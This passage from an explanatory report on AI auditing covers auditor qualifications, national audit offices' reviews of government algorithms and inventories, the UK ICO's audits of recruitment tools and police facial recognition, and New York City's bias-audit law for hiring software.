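Candidates for ISACA's AAIA exam must already hold an audit or accounting qualification, however much machine learning experience they have. ISACA evidently designed the certificate for auditors who need to learn AI. People in the field disagree about whether it is easier for auditors to learn AI or for AI experts to learn auditing, and about how much AI an auditor has to know.

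ISACA has published different views on how much technical knowledge auditors of AI need. An early commentary, *Empower Auditors to Think Big Picture on AI*, recommended leaving technical details to technologists so that auditors could concentrate on whether a system made sense for the company. In a later article about the certificate, ISACA cited research indicating that auditors of AI need to know the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics, and acknowledged that the technology is not widely understood among IT auditors.

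The earlier view has some merit, because many failures have little to do with mathematics. An auditor doesn't need to understand how a model learns to notice that engineers can approve their own changes, that nobody owns the model, or that the company has no way to withdraw it. Auditors also have habits that engineers may lack, such as asking for the record instead of accepting an explanation, and checking that a list is complete before sampling from it.

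But leaving the technical details to technologists is a problem when they are the people being audited. If the vendor's engineers accidentally tested the model on resumes from its training data, their report would show excellent results and have all the required signatures. An auditor who does not know why this overlap matters would probably accept the report. A machine learning expert would be more likely to ask about overlap, but might accept the vendor's list of changes without checking it.

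The usual compromise is a team with both auditing and machine learning skills. The IAASB's assurance standard allows an auditor to use an expert's work, but the auditor remains responsible for the conclusion and so has to know enough to question the expert. For example, if the expert reports that the model misses 22% of older women, the auditor should at least ask how many women that percentage represents.

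Banks instead divide the work between technically trained validators and internal auditors who check the validators' work. This looks like the most practical arrangement, because neither group has to learn the other's job. But it requires validators, and many organisations outside banking have none. Training their existing auditors will help them ask better questions, but for an important model these organisations should also hire someone who can test it.

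No published study appears to have compared how much the two kinds of auditor find in the same system, so the case for either kind still rests on examples like these.

### What the surveys measure

In *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, Loupe (2026) reports that 90% of internal audit functions use AI and 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans. The 77% figure is little indication of how thoroughly they examine AI, because an assessment could be anything from a few questions about employees' use of chatbots to a full test of a lending model.

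ISACA polled 681 "digital trust" professionals in Europe between 6 and 22 February 2026. The term covers security, risk and privacy staff as well as auditors. In *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*, Sims describes the most worrying result as the 59% of respondents who did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but people who answer a professional association's poll are probably not a random sample. Some may not have known the answer because halting systems is not their job. ISACA also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it released the results along with its new certificate in AI risk. The figure may still be right, but an auditor would give more weight to an organisation's timed attempt to switch a system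 off.

An earlier ISACA poll, from 2025, is larger and more relevant to competence. Maundrill reports that 32% of its more than 3,000 respondents said their organisation gave no employees any AI training. ISACA reported that 70% of respondents in audit and assurance expected to need more AI skills within a year to advance or keep their jobs. These answers show that auditors feel pressure to learn, but measuring how much they already know would take a test.

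### British plans for a profession

ISACA and the IIA mostly serve people who audit their own employer. The British government hopes to build a profession of third-party AI auditors. In its September 2025 roadmap, it considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It thought the first was the most promising.

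Anyone in Britain can sell an "AI audit" without a qualification. For now, the government is relying on its consortium to draw up the voluntary code of ethics and the skills framework, and has announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

A voluntary code is a modest start. ISACA can revoke the certificate of a member who breaks its code of ethics, but an unregistered auditor has no registration to lose. A code also does not change who pays for the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the audited party pays the separate organisation that employs the auditor. They also point out that the government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be.

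The skills framework may be more useful, particularly if it recognises experience in testing models. A machine learning engineer could then qualify as an AI auditor by learning about evidence, sampling and independence, without first becoming an accountant or a CISA.

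## Government audit offices and lists of public-sector algorithms

National audit offices are public bodies that check how a government spends its money and whether its policies work, and they usually report to parliament. Unlike many auditors of AI, they don't work for the organisation they audit or depend on it for their fee. Several have begun to audit the algorithms that ministries and agencies use, and the Dutch office has tried to count the government's AI systems.

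A national audit office has a legal right to the records it needs. If a client withholds a record from a hired auditor, the auditor can qualify the conclusion or resign, but can't force the client to hand it over. In Britain, a 1983 law entitles the head of the National Audit Office to any document reasonably needed for an examination, and a ministry can't avoid this by choosing another auditor. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) describes itself as an independent High Council of State with "unique and special powers to audit".

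In practice, an audit office's independence depends on trust and on its relations with other institutions, as well as on its legal rights. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) has recommendations on this. An audit office generally cannot order an agency to change an algorithm or switch it off. It publishes its findings and relies on ministers and parliament to act.

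### What five audit offices look for

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, a Norwegian audit document that draws on the white paper, dates it to 2020, with an update in 2023. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the German office's announcement, says the white paper is based on audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and published research.

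One of its Norwegian contributors, Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, summarises the main areas. Under project management and governance, the auditor asks what the agency wanted the model to achieve, and who will maintain it once the consultants have left. Under data, the auditor checks whether the agency tested the model on its own training data and whether it used more personal data than it needed. Under model development, the auditor looks for unfair treatment of groups and requests:

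- well-organised code with explanatory comments
- records of the hardware and software
- the reasons for choosing this algorithm, especially if its results are hard to explain
- a plan for maintaining the model once it is in use.

An auditor with enough knowledge of machine learning can use these documents to reproduce the model, and can train other models for comparison.

The British National Audit Office named three underlying risks in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*. Developers tend to optimise a numerical measure of performance and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may not tell the developers what they need, and the model can then slow routine work. Agencies without their own experts may accept a supplier's model that they cannot maintain or check for legal compliance.

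Beckstrom thinks an auditor doesn't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. Britain's National Audit Office expects auditors to understand common programming languages and cloud services. Its expectation seems safer, because auditors most need technical skill when the documentation is poor.

The five offices have since worked with Brazil's audit office on a newer catalogue, which separately covers evaluation before release, change control and monitoring in live use. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* presents the catalogue as a guide for public bodies too, so they can learn before an audit begins what auditors will ask.

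### Nine Dutch algorithms

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Netherlands Court of Audit drew up its own list of basic requirements for algorithms in 2021 because the government had none. The Court then used it to assess nine algorithms at nine organisations. It published the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer.

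The auditors began with an inventory from their earlier research and added examples from the press, the national ombudsman and a research institute. They chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques. Because they selected for risk, the results don't show what share of all government algorithms would fail.

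The requirements cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles apply to all four. Each risk has a matching question for the auditor to ask. For example, outside experts may leave and take their knowledge of the algorithm with them, so the auditor asks whether the agency has recorded its agreements with those experts.

Each organisation had to explain, with documents, how it limited every risk. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the risk that remained. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or some other measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if it had a high risk on even one important element.

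| What the algorithm helps to do | Technique | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Passed | |
| Send traffic fines to the right person | Data matching | Passed | |
| Flag welfare payments for municipalities to check | Data matching | Passed | |
| Assess applications for rent benefit | Decision tree | Failed | Control over access |
| Assess applications for the state pension | Decision tree | Failed | Control over access |
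| Assess claims for pandemic business support | Risk scoring | Failed | Control over access |
| Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Search function | Failed | No recorded agreements with the supplier |
| Check the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed | Agency can't see how it works |
| Predict where and when crime is likely | Machine learning | Failed | No check for bias |

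Both of the technically complex algorithms, for passport photos and crime, failed. This is weak evidence that complexity was the cause, because if six of nine algorithms fail, two chosen at random will both have failed 42% of the time.

None of the six organisations that failed could show that only the staff who needed access could see the data or change the algorithm. This was the most common fault, and the Court had been reporting similar weaknesses in government IT for years. They matter here because some simple systems operate on a large scale. The software that contains the rent benefit rules calculates several benefits, worth €15.8 billion a year, for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

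In the passport photo case, the Court's legal power to demand records was not enough, because the agency had no record showing whether the algorithm still worked as intended or rejected people of some nationalities more often. The agency couldn't tell either, since it didn't know which features of a photo the algorithm used. It had outsourced the algorithm under a contract with no clear terms about how it should work.

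Most of the nine organisations did not check for bias. The police predicted crime from historical data. If officers had patrolled some districts more heavily in the past, they would have recorded more crime there, and the system might keep sending them back. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that it could not rule out bias, but it had not demonstrated any either, because it judged the organisations' controls mainly from documents and interviews and did not compare outcomes between groups.

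The junior minister for digitisation asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them. Based on their replies, she decided that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. She responded quickly, but she relied on the opinions of the ministries' own officers to answer an external audit. Several organisations rejected some or all of the findings. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying, and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to deal with the risks.

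### Counting the government's AI

The Dutch government introduced its public Algorithm Register after the childcare benefits scandal, as DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) recounts. In that scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

For Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tried in the past five years. All 70 replied. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were in trials and 141 had ended. (The status of the other five was unknown.)

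Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the register. That percentage understates how complete the register was, because the 433 include trials and abandoned systems, and the government did not require every system to be registered. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

Organisations had assessed the risks of 132 (46%) of the 287 systems in use or in trials. They had not assessed 81 and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. Some explained that a trial was at too early a stage. That is reasonable for a tool that searches internal documents, but organisations had also not assessed a third of the systems they considered high-risk. The assessments ranged from full studies of the effects on human rights to quick scans, and the Court did not check their quality. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisation didn't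 know whether the system was meeting expectations.

In March 2026, SAI Israel (2026) announced the results of a parallel audit it had coordinated. Twelve audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, examined how well prepared their governments were for AI. The Dutch office did not take part, so the audit does not update its 2024 count.

### New York City's missing inventory

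In February 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The Comptroller is an elected official whose office can audit the city's agencies from outside the city government. His auditors examined the police, education, child welfare and buildings departments and found "significant shortfalls in oversight", according to a news report reposted by beSpacific. The office has separately audited how the city enforces its law on hiring software.

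For example, buildings over six storeys need a facade inspection every five years, and inspectors may use AI to look for defects in addition to any hands-on inspection. The Forum, a local newspaper, wrote that inspectors did not have to report whether they had used it. The buildings department therefore couldn't have compiled a full list of these tools from its inspection reports. If one of the tools turned out to miss cracks, the department wouldn't know which buildings to inspect again.

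The audit recommended that the city adopt a single framework for AI, look for gaps in its policies, and fill them. In a follow-up dated 27 August 2026, the Comptroller's office found that the city had carried out each recommendation only in part, Smart Cities Dive reported. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. It had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

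The city also still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A higher number could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more tools, and it doesn't show how many are missing from the inventory.

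BABL AI's *New York City Provides Update on AI Action Plan* reports that in November 2025 the City Council passed the GUARD Act, which requires a public inventory and an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office was due by June 2026. When Route Fifty reported on the follow-up, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing more. With six people, the office will probably still have to accept most of what agencies report without checking it.

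### Why the lists are incomplete

People disagree about what belongs on a list. *Netherlands* (2026), a legal study, reports that no Dutch statute defines an automated government decision, although many policy documents do. The justice ministry's guidelines define an algorithm as a formula or model that a computer executes to solve a problem or answer a question, which could cover almost any program. The Court's 2024 count used the narrower EU definition of AI and left out simple systems whose rules people write by hand. It would exclude a decision tree like the one for rent benefit, though that tree probably affects far more people than most of the 433 systems it included.

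Self-reporting is another cause. Both the Dutch count and New York's inventory depend on asking staff, which is the weakest kind of audit evidence. For the Dutch count, the Court contacted organisations that had left fields blank but did not check whether they had left out whole systems.

Agencies may also not know what they have bought. The Dutch organisations had bought 83 of the 287 systems in use or in trials (29%) from outside suppliers. One organisation told the Court that it could easily acquire AI without knowing, because so many IT products now contain it.

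Agencies often have little incentive to report a system, because reporting takes work and invites questions, while staying silent carries little risk. Dutch government policy set the deadline for registering important systems, so an agency that missed it faced no statutory penalty. The Algemene Rekenkamer identified the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems as an incentive to rate systems lower. Three organisations rated their fingerprint-matching tools differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. This isn't proof of evasion, because the rating depends on how an organisation uses a tool.

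An auditor can estimate how many tools an inventory is missing by compiling a second list from another source. Suppose a city's inventory contains 60 tools. The auditor searches the city's purchase records and finds 40 tools, of which 24 are in the inventory. If these 40 are typical, the inventory covers 24/40, or 60%, of all tools, and the city has about 60/0.6 = 100. With only 40 tools to check, the 95% interval for the coverage is wide, roughly 45% to 75%. The estimate of 100 is also probably too low, because free tools and features added by software updates tend to be missing from both lists.

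### What a partial list is good for

An incomplete list can still be useful. The best evidence for this is the Court's 2022 audit, which grew out of its earlier, incomplete inventory and in which auditors found serious weaknesses in six algorithms. In NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024), Ewout Irrgang, a member of the Court's board, argued that an organisation has to know its risks before it can control them. A list also gives members of parliament and journalists something specific to ask about. Research cited in the 2022 audit found that Dutch citizens care little about technical details and mainly want to know how an algorithm affects their privacy, why the government uses it and whether a person supervises it. A short entry can include all of this.

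A partial list misleads people who use it to calculate rates or to conclude that an agency has no algorithms. The missing systems are unlikely to be a random sample, since agencies probably leave out more of the tools that they bought without noticing the AI or would prefer not to discuss. A person who loses a benefit and finds no matching entry in the register can't be sure that no algorithm was involved.

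Dutch policy required agencies to publish all AI systems with a significant impact in the register by the end of 2025. In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress was still insufficient and that this left high-risk systems without adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's summary of the cabinet's letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). No official estimate of the register's coverage appears to have come out since the deadline. Anyone can count the entries online, but estimating what share of systems they represent would require another survey like the Court's, preferably one that checks the answers.

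## The UK data protection regulator's AI audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. It supervises companies as well as public bodies, unlike a national audit office. It can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, or fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces uses personal data, so the ICO can audit it even though the UK has no general law on AI.

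The ICO's guide to AI audits says that it audits organisations mainly with their consent. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 it can also issue an "assessment notice", which compels an organisation to let auditors check its compliance. Audits are free, and some organisations volunteer for them. The ICO approaches others after looking at complaints, data breaches, press reports and tips from whistleblowers.

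The audit criteria come mainly from the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Among other things, it requires organisations to use personal data fairly, collect no more than they need, and be able to show that they comply. An ICO auditor would therefore ask whether the resume-screening vendor is allowed to use applicants' data as it does, and also how accurate its model is.

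### From a consultation to a toolkit

In February 2020 the ICO asked for comments on draft guidance about auditing AI, written for both compliance staff and engineers. That July it published the final *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which explains at length how the law applies to AI, and in March 2023 it expanded the material on fairness. In October 2024 it added an audit framework with nine toolkits, including one for AI that breaks the ICO's expectations down into separate controls.

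Each entry in the AI toolkit gives a control, the risk of not having it, ways to meet the ICO's expectations and some optional extras. The table summarises the whole entry on managing changes. The last column gives example checks at the resume vendor, which changes its models 1,200 times a year.

| Part of the entry | The ICO's text, in summary | A possible check at the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Documented procedures let all parties manage new versions and changes effectively | Read the procedures |
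| Risk | A faulty release could expose or damage personal data, and may breach the duties to keep data secure and demonstrate compliance | Look for past releases that did this |
| Ways to meet the expectation | Control the release of changes, new versions, reconfigurations and security patches | Try to release a change without approval |
| | Agree a communication plan, so that all parties understand a change and can reassess its effect on privacy | Ask employers which changes they heard about |
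| | Log every change, with its date and recipients, and keep the history easy to find | Pick an old change and look it up |
| | Investigate overly frequent updates, which may be a sign of missing checks | Ask why there were 1,200 |
| | Review contracts after significant changes | Compare a contract with the current version |
| | Plan changes early enough to train the client | Compare training dates with release dates |
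| Options | Consult clients before releasing a change; help them update their risk assessments | None needed, since these are optional |

The entry links the control to legal duties, so an auditor can explain why a weakness matters. It leaves much to the auditor's judgement, since the ICO doesn't say how many updates are too many. Like the vendor's approval control, the entry doesn't cover whether a change makes the model worse, because the ICO treats accuracy and discrimination as separate areas.

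### How an audit runs

An audit begins with a meeting where the organisation and the ICO discuss a draft letter of engagement and agree the scope. The scope can cover areas such as statistical accuracy, discrimination, security and human review. The ICO sends the formal letter within a few days.

The auditors then read the organisation's policies, technical specifications, user agreements and training materials. They also read its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks to people, which the law requires before any high-risk use of their data. At this stage they mainly examine the design of the controls, and they may talk to key staff to understand the system.

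Next, the auditors test whether the controls operate. They interview staff, remotely or on site, and watch them work. They may also analyse performance figures, follow examples of personal data through the AI system and, "where appropriate", run their own tests of controls. At the end of each day they tell the organisation about any concerns, so that it can look for more evidence.

The auditors usually send a draft report 10 to 15 working days after the visit. They rate each area and give every recommendation a priority. The organisation accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation and writes an action plan stating how and by when it will respond, and who is responsible. The ICO then sends the organisation the final report and publishes an executive summary without the detailed findings.

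The regulator's ratings are high, reasonable, limited and very limited assurance. They mostly describe how well the organisation complies, unlike financial auditors' levels of assurance.

The ICO warns that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive" when a system handles a substantial volume of personal data. In that time, auditors could identify missing documents at the resume vendor and follow a few applications through its software, but they could hardly test for bias in models adapted for several hundred employers. The audited organisation also draws up the interview schedule, in consultation with the auditors, so the schedule may omit an engineer who regularly skips the approval procedure.

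The ICO sees audits as educational and rarely takes enforcement action after them, but it reserves the right to do so if it discovers a serious breach. The possibility of enforcement gives organisations a reason to fix what auditors find, though it may also make some of them less frank.

### Auditing recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for recruitment. Some tools searched databases for possible candidates, some scored written applications, and others assessed candidates through games or interviews. The audits did not cover generative AI or the analysis of biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. The companies consented to the audits, and the ICO's report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), does not name them.

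The auditors examined the same ten areas at each company: privacy management, data minimisation, relations with third parties, security, transparency, data protection impact assessments, trade-offs between privacy and other aims, training and test data, accuracy and bias, and human review. They relied mainly on documents and interviews, so they learned about bias largely from the companies' own tests.

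They made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations and partly accepted the other 3%, or roughly 287 and nine. (In its executive summary, the ICO simply counts all of them as accepted.)

Many companies checked accuracy and bias before launching a tool and again when they changed it, but they generally set their own accuracy targets. One company had not formally tested its tool before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random", a standard that an AUC of 0.51 would meet. The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades to managers trained to use them. It said the standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions without human involvement.

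Some of the most useful findings came from comparing companies' documents with what they did. One company stated in its privacy policy that it kept candidates' profiles for a year. But the year started again whenever the company updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. A company that made assessment games had not reviewed its data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. An auditor who asked only whether a retention policy and a DPIA existed would have missed both problems.

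### Guessing ethnicity from a name

A company needs to know which groups applicants belong to before it can look for bias. Many of the audited companies compared selection rates between groups (the impact ratio, which New York City's law on hiring software also uses) and wanted every group's rate to be at least four fifths of the highest. But several guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, often from the name alone, instead of asking for it.

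Wrong guesses about applicants' race can make a biased tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the company guesses race incorrectly for a quarter of each group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Black | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Guessed to be white (750 white, 250 Black) | 1,000 | 275 | 27.5% |
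| Guessed to be Black (750 Black, 250 white) | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |

The true ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which is well below four fifths. The company would calculate 22.5/27.5, or 0.82, and conclude that its tool had passed. Each guessed group contains some people from the other, which pulls the two rates together. If the groups are the same size and a share e of the guesses is wrong in each, whatever the tool decides about the applicant, then

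measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If a quarter of the guesses are wrong, the measured gap shrinks from ten points to five. Real errors are less random, because Black applicants whose names are common among white people are more likely to be put in the wrong group, and the tool may treat them differently from other Black applicants.

A company that knew its error rate could reverse this calculation and recover the true gap. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses to look for discrimination in lending, because lenders generally may not ask about race. The ICO's statement that inferred data will not be accurate enough therefore seems too strong. But a company can learn its error rate only by finding out some applicants' actual ethnicity, and the companies that guessed generally could not show that their guesses were reliable.

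Guessing also works only for broad categories, such as "Asian", and the companies could not guess characteristics such as disability. A guessed ethnicity has the same legal protection as one an applicant provides, so a company needs both a lawful basis and an additional legal condition to use it. The companies had not always identified these, and many candidates did not know that the companies had made guesses about them. One company used its guesses to let recruiters filter candidates by gender and ethnicity, instead of using them to reduce bias.

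The ICO suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. The answers are likely to be more accurate, although people who decline may differ from those who reply. One company that made assessment games used such a survey to check that its training and test data were representative, and ran an additional test on the candidates who had not answered.

### Vendors that called themselves processors

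Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. The controller has most of the duties, including finding a lawful basis and telling people what happens to their data. The ICO found that several companies had wrongly called themselves processors. Some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools.

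A company can be a processor and a controller at the same time. The resume vendor is a processor when it scores applications on the retail chain's instructions. When it combines resumes from several hundred employers to improve a central model, it is the controller for that work because it is using the resumes for its own purposes. It could remain a processor if it trained a separate model for each employer, using only that employer's data and instructions, as some of the audited companies did.

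A contract doesn't settle who the controller is. One company collected profiles from job networking sites and data sellers and built its search tool before it had any clients. Its contracts described the recruiters as controllers, but the recruiters could not have controlled work done before they signed up.

The mistake can leave candidates with nobody to explain how a tool uses their data. One company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the company's. Some of this was probably honest confusion, since the law is hard to apply to shared models. But the ICO also saw vague contracts that "appeared to be deliberately broad".

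### Police facial recognition

The ICO audited police use of facial recognition in 2025 and 2026. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition compares an image officers already have, such as a still from a security camera, with a database.

The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gives the results of the first audit, which covered two neighbouring forces. The auditors gave high ratings to live use, which applied only to South Wales, and to retrospective use. They made 17 recommendations, two of them high priority. The main areas for improvement all concerned documentation, such as consistently recording how long the forces keep data and showing which version of a policy is current.

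According to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*, the auditors concentrated on training, data retention and data protection impact assessments rather than on the technology. The ICO's *IC-418086-K1W9* (2025) shows that it withheld the full report when someone asked for it, so outsiders can't check how much the auditors examined.

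The ICO (2025) stressed that the result did not give other forces "the green light". It planned further audits, including one of London's Metropolitan Police, but its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) does not include that force in its list of audits.

Essex Police also agreed to an audit, according to the ICO's *Essex Police* (2026). The force had used live facial recognition 77 times, most recently on 26 August 2025, before pausing it. One of two academic studies it had commissioned suggested that the system might recognise some groups better than others. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the auditors came in November, when the system was not in use. They rated the force's live use "reasonable" and its retrospective use "high". They also checked how the force was managing the possible bias, and noted that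 a working group and a board were monitoring the accuracy and bias risks.

Measurements of the Essex system differ. In a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's usual setting, and it recognised men and Black participants more often than others. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured 89% at the same setting. The rates it measured ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men. It found no statistically significant differences between groups, but this does not prove that the system performs equally well for all of them. If the system recognises Black people more readily, a wanted Black person is more likely to be stopped than a white person wanted for the same offence.

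The watchlist can also introduce bias. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO told all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is on the list. Essex Police says in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that it does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. This is a poor reason, because crime data can be biased too.

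A more serious problem came to light outside the audits in December 2025, when the Home Office identified past bias in the algorithm that police forces across the UK used to search for faces in the Police National Database. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. In March 2026, the ICO published an audit that rated Leicestershire Police's retrospective use of facial recognition "reasonable". Among other things, the ICO recommended that the force mention its use of the national database in its facial recognition policy.

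The ICO published its overall report on 18 August 2026. In *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, Winson reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted or partly accepted all of them. The ICO found that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". The forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training and records, and checks on accuracy and bias. They also needed to make sure that images for retrospective searches came from appropriate sources, and to avoid keeping those images for too long.

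### What accepted recommendations leave unmeasured

After an organisation accepts a recommendation, it still has to carry it out, and the new control has to work, before a candidate or a passer-by might notice a difference. The ICO publishes good figures on acceptance but very little about these later steps.

After the recruitment audits, the regulator followed up with companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" its recommendations. It also asked the audited companies, but not job candidates, for feedback. The companies gave the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of privacy risks and 9.0 for helping them reduce those risks.

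An acceptance rate near 100% is not very surprising, because the recruitment companies had agreed to the audits and could choose how to respond, and the ICO did not name them. Companies with more to hide may have declined to take part. The ICO could have compelled them to take part, but a compulsory audit would probably have been slower and more adversarial.

Keeping the audited companies anonymous disadvantages employers and job applicants. The retail chain cannot use the report to find out whether its own vendor lets recruiters filter people by ethnicity. Readers cannot piece together one company's record from the case studies either, because the ICO uses the label "Organisation A" for different companies in different chapters. The report does give employers questions to ask, such as what data a vendor uses to test for bias and where the data came from. Small employers may have to accept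 what the vendor offers, because they have less power than large ones to insist on answers.

Some of the ICO's recommendations protect people even if they don't change who gets a job or who is stopped by police. A person who learns that a company holds a profile of them can ask for a copy or object. Deleting old profiles leaves less for a hacker to steal. The ICO could count these benefits too, for example by reporting how many people received a notice or how many profiles companies deleted.

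Effects on hiring would take more work to measure. The ICO could ask the companies that had guessed ethnicity for selection rates by group, based on survey answers, from before and after they changed their tools. Comparing these companies with similar ones it had not audited would help separate the effect of the audit from that of changes in the job market.

For the police, one obvious measure is the number of people officers stop because of a false match. Keaney has acknowledged that a false match can lead to "wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology, says 2.5 million people were scanned in Essex before the pause. The National Physical Laboratory measured one false match per 5,700 people with a watchlist of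 18,000 images, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. At those rates, 2.5 million scans would produce about 440 false matches with the larger watchlist, or 44 with the smaller one.

Essex Police had earlier reported only one incorrect alert in more than 383,000 attempts, though even the lower rate implies about seven. The force may have used shorter watchlists or a stricter setting, or failed to record some errors. An auditor with access to the alerts and the officers' reports could find out which. This would also address the public's main concern, since 53% of people in the ICO's research named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, ahead of officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

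### The coming code on automated decisions

The companies in the recruitment audits designed their tools to support human recruiters, not to replace them, but employers may use them differently. The retail chain's recruiters read only resumes that score above 70, so the software in effect rejects everyone else, even if the vendor calls its scores indicative. The ICO told recruiters not to use scores this way unless the tool is designed for it, but it audited the vendors rather than the chain.

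In March 2026 the ICO reported that it had since approached private and public employers that might be using automated decisions in recruitment. The employers took part voluntarily, as the vendors had. The ICO was preparing a report of its findings to accompany new guidance on automated decisions and profiling. That guidance will feed into a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

The government promised the code while the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was going through parliament. In March it was still drafting the secondary legislation that will require the ICO to write it. A statutory code carries more weight than the existing guidance and toolkit. Breaking it is not in itself an offence, but courts must take it into account where relevant. The 2025 Act also relaxed the rules on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so auditors will judge them under different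 law from that in force during the 2023 and 2024 audits.

The code could make the effects of audits easier to measure if it told employers which results to record. Useful figures would include the selection rate for each group, the number of applicants software rejected without a person reading their application, and how often a person reversed the decision after a complaint.

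## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In 2023 New York City became the first place to require employers to commission independent bias audits of commercial hiring software and publish the results. By contrast, the recruitment companies that the ICO audited had volunteered, and the regulator kept their names private. New York's audits are narrower than the ICO's. They compare how applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities fare, and the law sets no limit on how large the differences can be.

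The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) released two drafts of the detailed rules for comment before finalizing them, and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

### Which software the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under DCWP's rules, software meets the "substantially" condition only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of overruling, in which recruiters choose ten people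 to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

Suppose the retail chain hires for shops in New York. Because its recruiters read only resumes that score above 70, the law almost certainly applies. If the chain instead gave recruiters every resume with its score, and told them to give the score no more weight than work experience, the same model would fall outside the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can rarely check that decision.

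The law also does not cover software that searches a database for people who have not applied, or tools whose inputs and weights people set entirely by hand. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and report that most companies considered their tools exempt.

A covered employer has three duties:

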